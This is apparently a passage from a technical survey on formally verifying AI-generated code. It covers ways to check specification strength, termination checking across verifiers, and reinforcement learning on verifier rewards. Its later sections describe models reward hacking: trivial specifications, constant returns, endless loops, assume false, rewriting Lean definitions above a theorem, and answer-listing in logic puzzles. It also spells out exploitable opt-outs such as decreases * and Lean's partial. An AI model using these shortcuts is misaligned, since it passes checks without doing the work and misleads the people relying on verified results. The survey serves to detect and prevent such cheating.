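| Exact description of every case | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications correctly, but their values are misleading. The empty specification scores above zero because the verifier could not prove an unrelated range check in the altered code. The exact specification cannot reach 1 because two of the "faulty" versions behave the same as the original. Removing a precondition that wrongly excluded valid characters raised the model's score only from 0.36 to 0.39.

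Misu and colleagues instead score the precondition and the postcondition separately. They measure how much valid behaviour each one allows and how much invalid behaviour it excludes, counting only results that the verifier has proved. By this standard, just 35.6% of the accepted Java specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

### Running the specification on known cases

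Some specifications can run like ordinary code, returning true or false for a given input and output. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write such specifications, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Given a problem in plain English, the model writes two Verus predicates, one that recognises valid inputs and one that recognises correct outputs, but does not write the program itself.

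The evaluator checks each specification against four groups of cases. A search problem illustrates them. The task is to return the first position of a number in a sorted array, counting from 0, or −1 if the number isn't there.

| Group | Example | Correct verdict | Average cases per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept | 80 |
| Invalid inputs | 3, 2, 3, which is not sorted | Reject | 21 |
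| Correct outputs | −1 when searching the first array for 24 | Accept | 78 |
| Wrong outputs | 3 when searching it for 20 | Reject | 55 |

The last case, where the correct answer is 1, catches a postcondition that requires the right number at the returned position but doesn't require that position to be the first where the number occurs.

For each case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator compiles the specification into Rust and runs it. Verus could already do this for simple specifications, and Agarwal and colleagues extended the feature to sets, maps and conditions with several variables. Running the specification avoids much of the uncertainty in Lahiri's test, where a failed proof is hard to interpret. But it works only if each "for all" covers a limited range, since a computer cannot try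 every integer.

The wrong outputs come mostly from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that one contestant designs to break another's program after it has passed the official tests. If the hack succeeds, the broken program's output becomes a wrong output for the specification to reject. Because these outputs come from mistakes made by competent programmers, they are a much more demanding test than correct answers with a random number added.

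Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. The table shows the share of specifications that passed, first with only the valid inputs and correct outputs and then with all four groups:

| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the Codex specifications that accepted every valid case also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. Testing only with correct examples would have missed all of these. Three open-weight models passed 21.5% to 25.5% of the full tests, and their failures were often specifications that did not compile. Newer models would probably do better.

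Codex could often solve the problems it failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where each input had a single correct output and Codex's specification was wrong. Codex wrote a working Python program for 153 of them. It also approved 49 of 191 specifications of its own that the tests had shown to be wrong.

The main difficulty in checking a single candidate is finding the cases. Few tasks come with hacks, although old bug reports can serve the same purpose. Even a specification that passes every available case may accept a wrong output that nobody thought to include.

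### Checking whether only one output is allowed

Zeng and colleagues propose a test that needs no examples. A candidate earns their equivalence score if Dafny can prove two things: that the code satisfies the specification, and that the specification permits only what the code does. Ordinary verification covers the first. For the second, they generate a small method. Suppose `Max` has the contract `ensures r >= a`, which doesn't mention b. The generated method, slightly adapted, is:

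```
method CheckMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var r: int := *;
  assume {:axiom} r >= a;
  var value := Max(a, b);
  assert value == r;
}
```

The star gives `r` an arbitrary value, and the next line keeps only values that the postcondition allows. The assertion then requires every such value to equal the output of `Max`. If `a` is 1 and `b` is 2, `r` could be 5, so the assertion fails and the candidate gets no score.

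When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called method's contract, so the check amounts to testing whether that contract allows exactly one output for each input. The full contract for `Max` does, and so does the full sorting contract, because a given collection of integers has only one sorted order. Without the multiset condition, the sorting contract allows many outputs for the same input and fails the check.

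Zeng and colleagues applied the score to three existing collections of verified Dafny programs:

| Collection | Share with the equivalence score |
|---|---|
| DafnySynthesis | 76.2% |
| CloverBench | 61.3% |
| DafnyBench | 43.1% |

Not all of the rest are too weak. A sort that orders customers by age may put two 40-year-olds in either order, so a good contract can allow several outputs. Lahiri had considered a similar check two years earlier and rejected it, partly for this reason and partly because it gives no credit to a contract that is useful but incomplete.

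The proof may also fail for technical reasons. One contract that Zeng and colleagues call weak is for a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array. To repair it, they added the condition that the array's length stays the same. But a Dafny array can't change length, so the original contract already determined the result, and the fault was probably in how the check represents the array. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore adds a separate procedure for certifying that a specification is weak, rather than relying on a failed proof alone.

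More seriously, a specification can get the score by repeating the code. If a model fills the array with zeros and writes the postcondition that every element is zero, the contract allows exactly one output, so the candidate gets the score.

One task in the benchmark asks how many ways an organiser can arrange players in a tournament bracket. A model wrote a program that starts at 1 and doubles the count for each additional player, with the postcondition that the result is 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n players. The code matches the specification, but both are wrong. GPT-5 had the best result on the benchmark's new problems, producing matching code and specifications for 2.65% of them. Many of those solutions were simplified programs that did not do what the task asked.

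To catch such cases, Zeng and colleagues have one model translate the specification back into English and a second model compare the translation with the task. The second model rated the tournament specification 5 out of 100 and the museum specification 0. Both ratings seem right, but the explanations printed with them are about different problems, involving ski resorts and mountain elevations, so these examples are poor evidence that the comparison works.

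### How often models write weak specifications

The risk should be greatest when a model writes both the code and the specification, because it can make the specification fit whatever code it managed to verify. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 154 tasks from an annual verification competition. The models had to write the specification, the program and the proof from an English description, using each of seven verification tools.

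The best model, o3-mini, passed the verifier on only 3.6% of the tasks at the first attempt and 9.4% within five. Deng and colleagues then asked each model whether its own verified solutions matched the task. On average, the answer was yes for only 43% of them.

The average combines very different rates across models. Llama approved 16% of its accepted solutions and o3-mini 82%. Qwen approved 75%, but it had only about a dozen accepted solutions. With Verus, five of the nine models approved none of theirs. Deng and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves and found most models' answers honest, with o3-mini as the exception. They regard the figures as an optimistic upper bound. The measure doesn't separate trivial specifications from other mismatches, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

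Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, looked for trivial specifications more directly. They collected 60 contest problems (NL2VC-60) and gave 11 of them to seven open-weight models. They used Dafny to check each program against the model's own specification, then ran the program on test cases from uDebug, a site where contestants share difficult inputs. The tests revealed "several instances" in which a weak specification had let a model pass verification, for example by returning a constant.

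They do not report how many. In their best-known result, Gemma 4 31B solved 10 of the 11 problems when it could repair its programs after seeing Dafny's errors. But this figure counts programs that Dafny accepted, so it doesn't show how many of the ten also passed the uDebug tests. Neither study gives a reliable rate for trivial specifications, though both suggest they are common enough to check for every time.

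Zeng and colleagues found that models wrote noticeably better specifications when they wrote them first, from the description alone, and added the code later. For the museum task, this produced a contract that states exactly when each of the four answers is correct. The models could write specifications and code separately but did badly when they had to produce both at once.

### A strong contract for the wrong task

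These tests can show that a postcondition is too weak, but not that it describes what the user wanted. If a user asks for ascending order and the model specifies descending order but keeps the multiset condition, the postcondition will still reject every useless program and every corruption of the program's own results, and it will allow exactly one output for each input.

In a less obvious example that Lahiri found, the task was to remove every element that occurs more than once, so 1, 2, 2, 3 should become 1, 3. GPT-4 instead specified a method that keeps one copy of each value, which gives 1, 2, 3. Many people would read "remove duplicates" that way too. Making the postcondition stronger would not have helped. The mistake was found because the benchmark included expected outputs that the model had not written.

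## Checking that verified code terminates

A routine that never returns cannot violate its postcondition, so a program that runs forever without sorting anything may satisfy even the full sorting contract.

### Partial and total correctness

Li, Zilberstein and Silva (2024), in *Total Outcome Logic*, distinguish partial correctness, which does not guarantee termination, from total correctness, which does. The partial claim, written {P} s {Q}, is that if P holds at the start and program s finishes, Q holds at the end. The total claim, written [P] s [Q], adds that s finishes.

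The difference matters for loops and recursion. For a loop with condition b, body s and invariant I, the rule for partial correctness is:

If {I ∧ b} s {I}, then {I} while b do s {I ∧ ¬b}

Under the partial-correctness rule for loops, if each pass preserves the invariant, then after the loop the invariant still holds and the loop's condition is false. Suppose the condition is "true" and the body does nothing. Every pass preserves the invariant "true", so by the rule, "true and not true" holds after the loop. This contradiction implies any postcondition, so the endless loop is partially correct for every contract.

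Total correctness also requires a termination measure, an integer expression v that gets smaller on every pass and cannot do so for ever:

If I ∧ b ⟹ v ≥ 0 and [I ∧ b ∧ v = x] s [I ∧ v < x], then [I] while b do s [I ∧ ¬b]

Here x records the value of v before the pass. A body that does nothing leaves v equal to x, so the endless loop fails the check. Robert Floyd proposed this technique, according to Diffblue's documentation for its code contracts.

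### A sort that never returns

This Dafny method keeps both postconditions of the sorting contract:

```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures Sorted(a)
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == old(multiset(a[..]))
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The two `decreases *` lines tell Dafny not to try to prove termination. Dafny should accept the method with these lines, but would otherwise report that it cannot prove termination. A program that calls `Sort` will hang at the call, so the guarantee is useless, even though it is true because no run ever returns an unsorted array.

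Some tools accept code that never terminates without requiring any special mark. An older guide to Creusot, a verifier for Rust, includes a function that loops forever but whose contract specifies the result 42, and it verifies by default. In the tutorial for Gobra, a verifier for Go from the Viper project, a program calls a function that never returns, and Gobra proves the assertion after the call that the result is 1. According to the tutorial, this is fine because the program never reaches the assertion. That reasoning is logically correct, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the user will ever get a result.

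### Proving that a loop ends

Binary search shows how a measure works, and why a termination proof can catch an honest mistake. The loop looks for the first position in a sorted array whose element is at least `key`:

```
while low < high
  invariant 0 <= low <= high <= a.Length
  decreases high - low
{
  var mid := (low + high) / 2;
  if a[mid] < key { low := mid + 1; } else { high := mid; }
}
```

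The measure is `high - low`, the number of positions still to search. Whenever the loop runs, `low` is less than `high`, so rounding down gives low ≤ mid < high. There are two cases:

- If the loop moves `low`, the new measure is high − (mid + 1). This is smaller than high − low because mid + 1 is greater than `low`.
- If the loop moves `high`, the new measure is mid − low, which is smaller because `mid` is less than `high`.

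The invariant keeps the measure from going below 0, so the loop must end. As Viper's tutorial points out for a similar search, `high` alone would not work as a measure because it stays the same whenever `low` changes.

Suppose a programmer writes `low := mid` instead of `low := mid + 1` in a binary search. On the array 10, 20, a search for 10 still works, but a search for 20 never ends. It soon reaches a state where `low` is 0 and `high` is 1, so `mid` is 0 and the loop keeps setting `low` to 0. The faulty search is still partially correct, because any answer it returns is right. The failed termination proof may be the only sign of the bug.

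Dafny often finds the measure itself. According to Dafny's *Termination*, when a loop's condition has the form A < B, the verifier tries B − A as the measure, so the `decreases` line above is optional. A measure can also be a list of values, which Dafny compares in dictionary order. For example, the Ackermann function takes m and n. Some of its recursive calls make n larger, but only when m gets smaller, so the pair m, n still decreases.

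A failed termination proof does not show that a program loops forever. The same tutorial gives a program that follows the Collatz rule until it reaches 1, and proving that the program always stops would prove the Collatz conjecture.

### Defaults and opt-outs

"Running code" in this table means code that the compiler keeps:

| Tool | Default for running code | Opt-out | Limit on the opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
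| Dafny | Must terminate | `decreases *` | Not allowed on functions, ghost methods or lemmas |
| Verus | Loops and recursive functions need a measure | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | Does not apply to specifications or proofs |
| Lean | Recursive definitions need a justification | `partial`, `unsafe` | The logic ignores the body of a `partial` function, and theorems cannot mention an `unsafe` one |
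| Rocq | Recursive definitions must pass the guard checker | `Unset Guard Checking`, `bypass_check(guard)` | None, so it can make the logic inconsistent |
| F* | Must terminate (the effect `Tot`) | The effects `Dv` and `Div` | Total code and specifications cannot use the result |
| Frama-C | Must terminate | `terminates \false` | A function that must terminate cannot reach a call to it |
| Gobra | No check | The check starts only with `decreases` | `decreases _` assumes termination without proof |

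Dafny's *Specifications* requires `decreases *` on any method that contains a loop that might not terminate or calls a method that might not terminate. If a harness preserves `Sort`'s original contract, which has no `decreases *`, the model therefore can't get around the termination check by moving the endless loop into a helper method either. But the harness must include termination annotations when it compares the contract with the original. A rule that protects only `requires` and `ensures`, like the one for *DafnyBench*, would let the model add `decreases *` to `Sort`.

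Verus gives a weaker guarantee. A measure shows that a function terminates only if everything it calls also terminates, so Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes the check on running code as "a lint, not a complete guarantee". A model could write a `sort` with no loops that calls a helper with the attribute and an endless loop. The attribute can also cover a whole module or crate (a Rust package), so a reviewer has to look beyond the function itself.

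If a function's contract has no `terminates` clause, Frama-C adds the requirement that the function terminate. For a loop with no measure, the tool must prove that the loop is unreachable whenever the function has to terminate. With `terminates \false`, the function never has to terminate, so the proof is trivial. The option `-wp-variant-with-terminates` applies the same condition to loops that do have a measure, so with `terminates \false` even a measure that never decreases passes. Users can also define their own ordering for a measure, and Frama-C assumes without proof that nothing can decrease forever in that ordering.

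In F*, the opt-out appears in the function's type. *The Effect of Total Computations* explains that a term with the default effect `Tot` terminates and may depend only on other `Tot` terms. Slides on F* give an interpreter for a small programming language as an example use of `Dv`, which allows non-termination, because the program being interpreted may loop forever.

Lean's `partial` seems safe for a sorting task because theorems that depend on what the function's body does can't be proved. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* says that the kernel checks the function's type, discards the body and treats the function as an unknown constant. Lean only requires that the return type contain at least one value, because otherwise a function that never terminates could "return" a proof of `False`.

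But a return type can itself contain the specification. Take the earlier homework problem, which asks for a prime greater than n:

```
partial def nextPrime (n : Nat) :
    { p : Nat // n < p ∧ p.Prime } :=
  nextPrime n
```

The return type consists of primes greater than `n`, each packaged with a proof. The model has to prove that such a prime always exists, which follows from a standard library theorem. Lean should then accept the definition, and the theorem that `nextPrime n` is a prime greater than `n` follows from the type alone, even though the program never returns. The axiom listing should show nothing unusual, so a reviewer has to search for `partial` in the source.

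Another Lean feature, the partial fixpoint, does allow proofs about functions that may not terminate. Suppose `sort` returns either a list or `none`, and the theorem is only that any list it returns is in order. A function that only calls itself satisfies this theorem, because its result in Lean's logic is `none`. The theorem should also include that `sort` always returns a list, which would rule that function out.

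### Lemmas that call themselves

Non-termination is far more dangerous in a proof, where it can establish something false. Suppose the model adds this lemma:

```
lemma AlreadySorted(a: array<int>)
  ensures Sorted(a)
{
  AlreadySorted(a);
}
```

Dafny takes a called lemma's contract as given, so when `AlreadySorted(a)` calls itself, the call supplies `Sorted(a)`, which is what the lemma has to prove. If Dafny accepted this circular proof, the body of `Sort` could be the single line `AlreadySorted(a);`. The compiler removes calls to lemmas, so the program would not hang. It would return 3, 1, 2 unchanged, even though Dafny had verified that the result was sorted.

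Dafny rejects a lemma that calls itself with the same argument, because no measure gets smaller. A model cannot switch this check off, since lemmas may not carry `decreases *`. Splitting the circular argument between two lemmas does not evade the check either, because Dafny detects groups of routines that call each other.

Verus' *Recursive exec and proof functions, proofs by induction* shows the same trick in its simplest form, a proof function named `circular_reasoning` that has the postcondition `false` and calls itself. The guide also shows a legitimate lemma that calls itself. It states that if i ≤ j, then triangle(i) ≤ triangle(j), where triangle(n) is 0 + 1 + … + n. To prove this for j, the lemma calls itself with j − 1 and then needs one more step. This is ordinary proof by induction rather than circular reasoning because the measure j falls by 1 with each call until it reaches 0,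 where there is nothing left to prove.

Functions in specifications also need a termination check. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* defines `bogus(i)` as `bogus(i) + 1`. If Verus accepted the definition, `bogus(3)` would equal `bogus(3) + 1`, and subtracting `bogus(3)` from both sides would give 0 = 1.

In Rocq, programs and proofs are the same kind of term, so one termination check, the guard checker, has to cover both. An example in the Coq manual switches off this check and defines a function `f` that takes a number, is declared to return a proof of `False`, and calls itself with the same number. Rocq accepts the definition, and `f 0` is then a proof of `False`.

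People can have innocent reasons to switch the checker off, because it rejects some functions that terminate. The manual's example is again the Ackermann function, whose most natural form needs the opt-out. But the manual also gives a version that nests one recursive function inside another and passes the normal check. A reviewer of generated code can reasonably insist on a version like that.

### Have models used endless loops?

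Few cases of models cheating through non-termination seem to be on record, if any. Neither Di and colleagues nor Strelbytska and colleagues included endless loops in their searches for cheating. Tan lists three ways a model exploited its reward in training, none involving non-termination: it wrote the trivial specifications described earlier, called helper functions that gave away the answer, and earned partial credit for code that compiled but did not verify.

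The tools' defaults probably explain some of this. Dafny and Verus accept an endless loop only if the code explicitly opts out of termination checking, and a harness that inserts the model's code under a fixed contract blocks Dafny's opt-out. A weak postcondition, when one is available, is also easier to exploit than an endless loop.

Still, an evaluation that doesn't check for `decreases *` would count the endless `Sort` as a success, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. Tan's later training runs penalised changed specifications and bypass statements such as `assume false`. A detector that covered only assumptions would give an endless loop a full score wherever the model could edit the method's contract. The loop takes only a few lines and verifies against any postcondition, so a model that found it once during training could use it on every task.

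### What to check

The simplest protection is to require a termination proof for everything that is supposed to finish. Dafny, Verus and Frama-C do this by default. Gobra does it only if the contract includes `decreases`. For Creusot, the guide's remedy is the `terminates` attribute, which bans all loops in the version described there. The harness should reject any opt-out listed in the table that was not in the original task, along with Lean's partial fixpoints and Gobra's `decreases _`.

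In Dafny, a reviewer can also put `assert false;` at the end of the method's body. For the endless `Sort`, the assertion succeeds, which shows that no run reaches it. Frama-C's optional smoke tests similarly look for dead code and for calls that never return. The `assert false;` check can miss nontermination, however. If the body of `Sort` were just `Sort(a);`, with `decreases *` in the contract, the method would still verify, but the assertion would fail because the verifier can assume only the two postconditions after the recursive call. The assertion would also fail for the faulty binary search, which finishes on some inputs.

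Running the compiled program under a time limit catches both versions of the endless sort at the first call. The test needs several kinds of input, because the faulty search finds 10 but hangs on 20. Exceeding the limit does not prove that the program would run forever, but the user may not care about the difference. The earlier `sort` that searches through all orderings of a list is totally correct but too slow to be useful for 20 elements, because a termination proof puts no practical limit on running time.

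Automatic termination checkers can help when the verifier does not check termination itself. ESBMC, a model checker for C and other languages, tries to show either that a loop always exits or that some run never leaves it. If it can show neither, it reports "UNKNOWN".

### Programs that should run for ever

A web server is supposed to keep running, so `decreases *` on its main loop is legitimate. But a postcondition on that loop is worthless, because a server that ignores every request would satisfy it. The specification needs a progress property instead, such as the earlier example that every request is eventually granted.

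*Verifying non-terminating programs with IO in F* notes that specifications covering infinite runs are much more complicated, but that in practice usually only a server's main loop runs forever. The project therefore uses one effect for code that must terminate and another for code that might not. A reviewer can ask for the same division in Dafny, with `decreases *` on the main loop and the method containing it, and a termination proof for the code that handles each request. A handler that hangs will then fail verification. The termination proofs do not show that the main loop passes every request to a handler, so the reviewer still has to check this.

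## Training models on a verifier's verdict

A verifier can grade millions of programs without human help, which makes it an attractive source of reward for training language models. But training makes occasional shortcuts frequent, because the model learns to repeat whatever the verifier accepted.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Training of this kind is called reinforcement learning, and several projects in this section use a version of it called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of K answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward r with those of the others:

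advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the task is to sort an array, but the contract requires only `Sorted(a)`. The model writes eight programs. Seven are real sorting algorithms whose loop invariants are too weak for the proof, and each gets a reward of 0.1 for compiling. The eighth fills the array with zeros, verifies, and gets a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so the zero-filling program gets an advantage of 2.65 and each real sort gets −0.38. The update therefore makes the model less likely to write a sorting algorithm.

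If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a pass-or-fail reward and a chance p that each answer passes, the probability that a group contains both passes and failures is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt passes with probability p, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including at least one pass when p is 1%, and over 99% when p is 50%. A model that is bad at proofs therefore learns first from the tasks it already passes occasionally, which probably include those with a loophole.

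### Tan's first training run

In an MIT thesis from May 2026, Tan trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write verified Dafny. The tasks came from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which includes Dafny versions of problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Each prompt contained an English description, a contract, and a method with an empty body. Tan used 618 prompts for training and kept 265 for validation.

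The model wrote eight answers to each training prompt, and each answer earned one of three rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Compiles, verifies and passes the anti-cheating check | 1.0 |
| Compiles and passes the anti-cheating check, but does not verify | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The anti-cheating check compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals, ignoring differences in spacing. It also rejected escape hatches such as `assume false` and `{:verify false}`.

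The training system called Dafny about 200,000 times over the run. The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the training reward had risen to 0.752, a sign that the model was beginning to overfit its training tasks.

These average rewards can be slightly higher than the pass rates, because code that compiles but doesn't verify also receives some reward. If a share v of the answers verified, the average reward lies between v and v + 0.1(1 − v). A reward of 0.581 therefore means that between 53% and 58% of the answers verified, which is still a large improvement on 2% or less.

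### What the model had learned

Tan read the model's full answers to five validation prompts, which the run saved at each checkpoint. The accepted programs were often very short, and the model soon settled on nearly the same text at every checkpoint. One accepted program was `result := 0`, the answer to Cowbell Packing from the first section. The task's postcondition does not mention any of the three inputs, so the program can ignore them, and always returning 17 would also have earned the full reward.

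The second example is about the area of a farm. Shortened and with simpler names, it reads:

```
function FarmArea(w: int, h: int): int
{ w * h - w - h + 1 }

method Solve(w: int, h: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == FarmArea(w, h)
{
  r := FarmArea(w, h);
}
```

The prompt contained a function that computes the answer, and the model called it. For a 5-by-4 farm, the program returns 12.

Tan classes both as specification hacking, but they differ for someone deciding whether to accept the program. The Cowbell program is useless. The farm program returns exactly what the contract describes, so it is correct if the formula is, and a human programmer might well have written the same line. The leaked answer is mainly a problem for training, because copying a function's name teaches the model nothing about algorithms or proofs.

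Tan also saw the model drift towards standard templates that compiled but did not verify, as one would expect when compiling alone earns a reward of 0.1.

### Strict success and the hack rate

To separate honest results from the rest, Tan defines two measures. A raw pass is a candidate that the verifier accepts. A strict success must meet two more conditions:

StrictSuccess = RawPass ∧ SpecPreserved ∧ NoForbiddenConstructs

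`SpecPreserved` means that the candidate leaves the protected parts of the task unchanged. These are the method signatures, the types, the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, and any annotations the task supplies about termination or about what the code may read and modify. `NoForbiddenConstructs` means that the candidate uses no forbidden escape hatch. The hack rate is the share of raw passes that are not strict successes:

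HackRate = Pr(StrictSuccess = 0 | RawPass = 1)

Suppose a model submits 100 candidates and Dafny accepts 60 of them. Of these, six change the contract and four others use `assume`. That leaves 50 strict successes, and the hack rate is 10/60, or about 17%.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 strict successes are programs like `result := 0`. The hack rate is still 17%, even though only half of the accepted programs do what they should. The Cowbell program counts as a strict success because it leaves the contract unchanged and uses no escape hatch. The weakness was in the task before the model received it, and neither condition tests for that.

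The hack rate can fall while the model gets worse. If the model learns to return a constant on 30 more tasks with weak contracts, there are 90 raw passes and 80 strict successes, and the hack rate drops to 11%.

Tan reports no measured hack rate for any training run. The first run's reward already excluded the cheating its check could detect, so most of the answers counted in the 0.581 are probably strict successes.

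The difficulty grows when the model also has to write the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) describes training models to write specifications for existing Dafny code, with a reward for specifications that Dafny could verify. The models produced weak specifications that verified trivially, so the developers added a reward based on a specification's strength relative to others.

### Training on better specifications

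To address this, Tan removed the bad tasks, this time starting with the whole Dafny part of the benchmark, 2,334 tasks from eight sources. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept 1,149 tasks with faithful contracts, little leakage and some difficulty, and used 919 for training and 230 for testing.

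The filter removed about half of all tasks. APPS lost the largest share of any source, 71%, which left 196 of its 677 tasks. This suggests that flawed or very easy tasks contributed a lot to the first run's success, but the ratings come from a single model, and five inspected prompts are too few to quantify the effect.

When Tan repeated the training on the filtered tasks, the reward on the test tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward also fell, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. The final figure is an average reward that includes 0.1 for each program that compiles, although Tan later treats it as a pass rate of 9.7%. A model would score about the same if nearly all its programs compiled but none verified.

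The next run gave the model up to four attempts at each task and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. The reward for success on attempt t was 0.75ᵗ⁻¹, which is 1 for the first attempt and 0.42 for the fourth. Changing the specification or bypassing the proof now carried a penalty of 0.5. The share of test tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to a peak of 32.5% and ended at 31.1%.

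Tan changed several things at once, including switching to a model with 30 billion parameters, so the result does not show how much the error messages helped. They seem to have helped little. Of the 90 successes in the validation logs, 87 came on the first attempt. When the first attempt failed during training, the model then submitted empty or almost empty edits in about half the cases.

### When the checker leaves part of the file open

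Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a model with 560 billion parameters to write Lean proofs. Around step 80, the share of accepted proofs jumped because the model was exploiting its checker. The checker required only that the file compile and that the final theorem match the original, so the model could edit everything above the theorem. Rute used the same freedom to redefine `+` and prove that 1 + 0 = 0.

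The developers wrote a parser that inspects the whole file for forbidden changes, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems. The hack rates in the last row follow from their counts, taking the proofs that pass the new check as strict successes:

| | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
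| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The final theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The file also passes the new check | 286 | 499 |
| Hack rate | 71% | 30% |

The first model looked nearly perfect by the old standard. The second looked much worse by that standard but produced 74% more proofs that passed the new check. Its hack rate was still high, perhaps because training resumed from a point after the cheating had begun.

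A substitute for the verifier can also be the weak point. Running Lean on every proof is slow, so *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) tests neural networks that predict Lean's verdict during training. A model trained with the best predictor, with Lean still checking about 43% of the proofs, solved 62.2% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for a model trained on Lean alone. Two weaker predictors became unreliable as the model trained against them. By step 250, one was accepting 74.1% of the proofs it should have rejected, and the other was accepting 99.6%.

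### Filtering data that models generate

Shortcuts can spread through the examples in a model's prompts, without any change to its weights. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) had Llama 3.1 70B translate 562 Dafny programs into Verus over several rounds. Each round added its verified translations to a pool, and later prompts included random examples from it.

Three filters decided which translations could join:

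- A list of text patterns rejected `assume(false)`, code that Verus had been told to ignore, and trivial preconditions.
- A language model compared the translation's specification and algorithm with the Dafny original.
- Another prompt asked for very simple programs that satisfied the specification, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of them verified, the specification was too weak and the translation was discarded.

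The last filter is an automated version of trying a useless program, and it would probably have caught Cowbell Packing.

To see what the filters contributed, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them and ran the process on 100 programs. The model used `assume(false)` in one translation, which then became an example for later prompts. Although the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, that one example was enough for the model to soon start using the trick in all its programs. When the developers blocked it, the model switched to trivial specifications and a rarely used debugging option that permits infinite loops.

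In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di and colleagues worked on a much larger scale and did change the model's weights. Their model wrote Rust programs with specifications and Verus proofs, and they trained its next version on the ones Verus accepted. It produced 43.2 million programs. Removing near-duplicates left 14.7 million, of which Verus verified 7.7 million, and 6.9 million remained after Verus was updated.

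Di and colleagues use the filters described in earlier sections, which look for altered specifications and added assumptions. They write that without these filters the model "will tend to cheat more and more". They give no figures for a run without filters, so *AlphaVerus* is the better evidence for this effect.

One model also used an endless loop to pass verification. The task was to return the largest number seen so far at each position in a list. The model wrote sensible code but no invariants, and just before the final line it added a loop that does nothing forever. Verus accepted the postconditions because no run could reach the end of the function. Models took the same shortcut in *AlphaVerus*. Verus now rejects such loops by default.

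The two projects differ most in how they treat weak specifications. Di and colleagues' anti-cheating rules check that the model kept its specification when it added the proof, but not whether the specification was worth proving. *AlphaVerus* does test this, and it also has a human-written Dafny program to compare with. Di and colleagues' model invents its own tasks and has no such original, so an unknown share of the 6.9 million programs could have trivial specifications. Training on this data still raised a smaller model's success rate from 14% to 84% on 150 short Verus tasks written independently of the project.

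### The same pattern in logic puzzles

Identifying exactly when a program exploits a weak contract is hard because someone has to decide what the contract should have said. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using puzzles. The model receives descriptions of several trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the directions.

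A model can satisfy this verifier by listing the answer for each train, such as "train 0 goes east", instead of finding a rule. To detect this, the researchers rename all the trains and cars and test the answer again. A list fails because train 0 no longer exists, but a rule about red cars still works because renaming doesn't change their color.

OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, and the older GPT-4o on none. OpenAI has not published how it trained either model, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Helff and colleagues came much closer with a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for about 500 steps. The verifier used the original names for one copy and new names for the other.

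In the run with the original names, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with renaming, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The comparison covers one model and one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the renaming.

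Listing the trains is like returning 0 for Cowbell Packing. The model does not tamper with the verifier or the task, and its answer meets every stated requirement. The fix in the experiment was also a stricter requirement rather than a better search for cheating.

### Making shortcuts cost more

In Tan's first run, a detected cheat earned 0, the same as a program that did not compile. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, arrange the rewards so that cheating is always worse than an honest attempt:

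| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, task unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The middle scores come from Ω, a weighted share of the facts that the verifier has to establish. For each category c, such as postconditions or array accesses, the system counts the required facts N before the model starts. If e of them fail, the category's share is

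r = max(0, N − e) / N

and Ω is the average of these shares, with postconditions weighted most heavily when the model writes the code. Fixing N in advance keeps the model from earning credit with easy facts of its own, such as a loop invariant that says only `true`.

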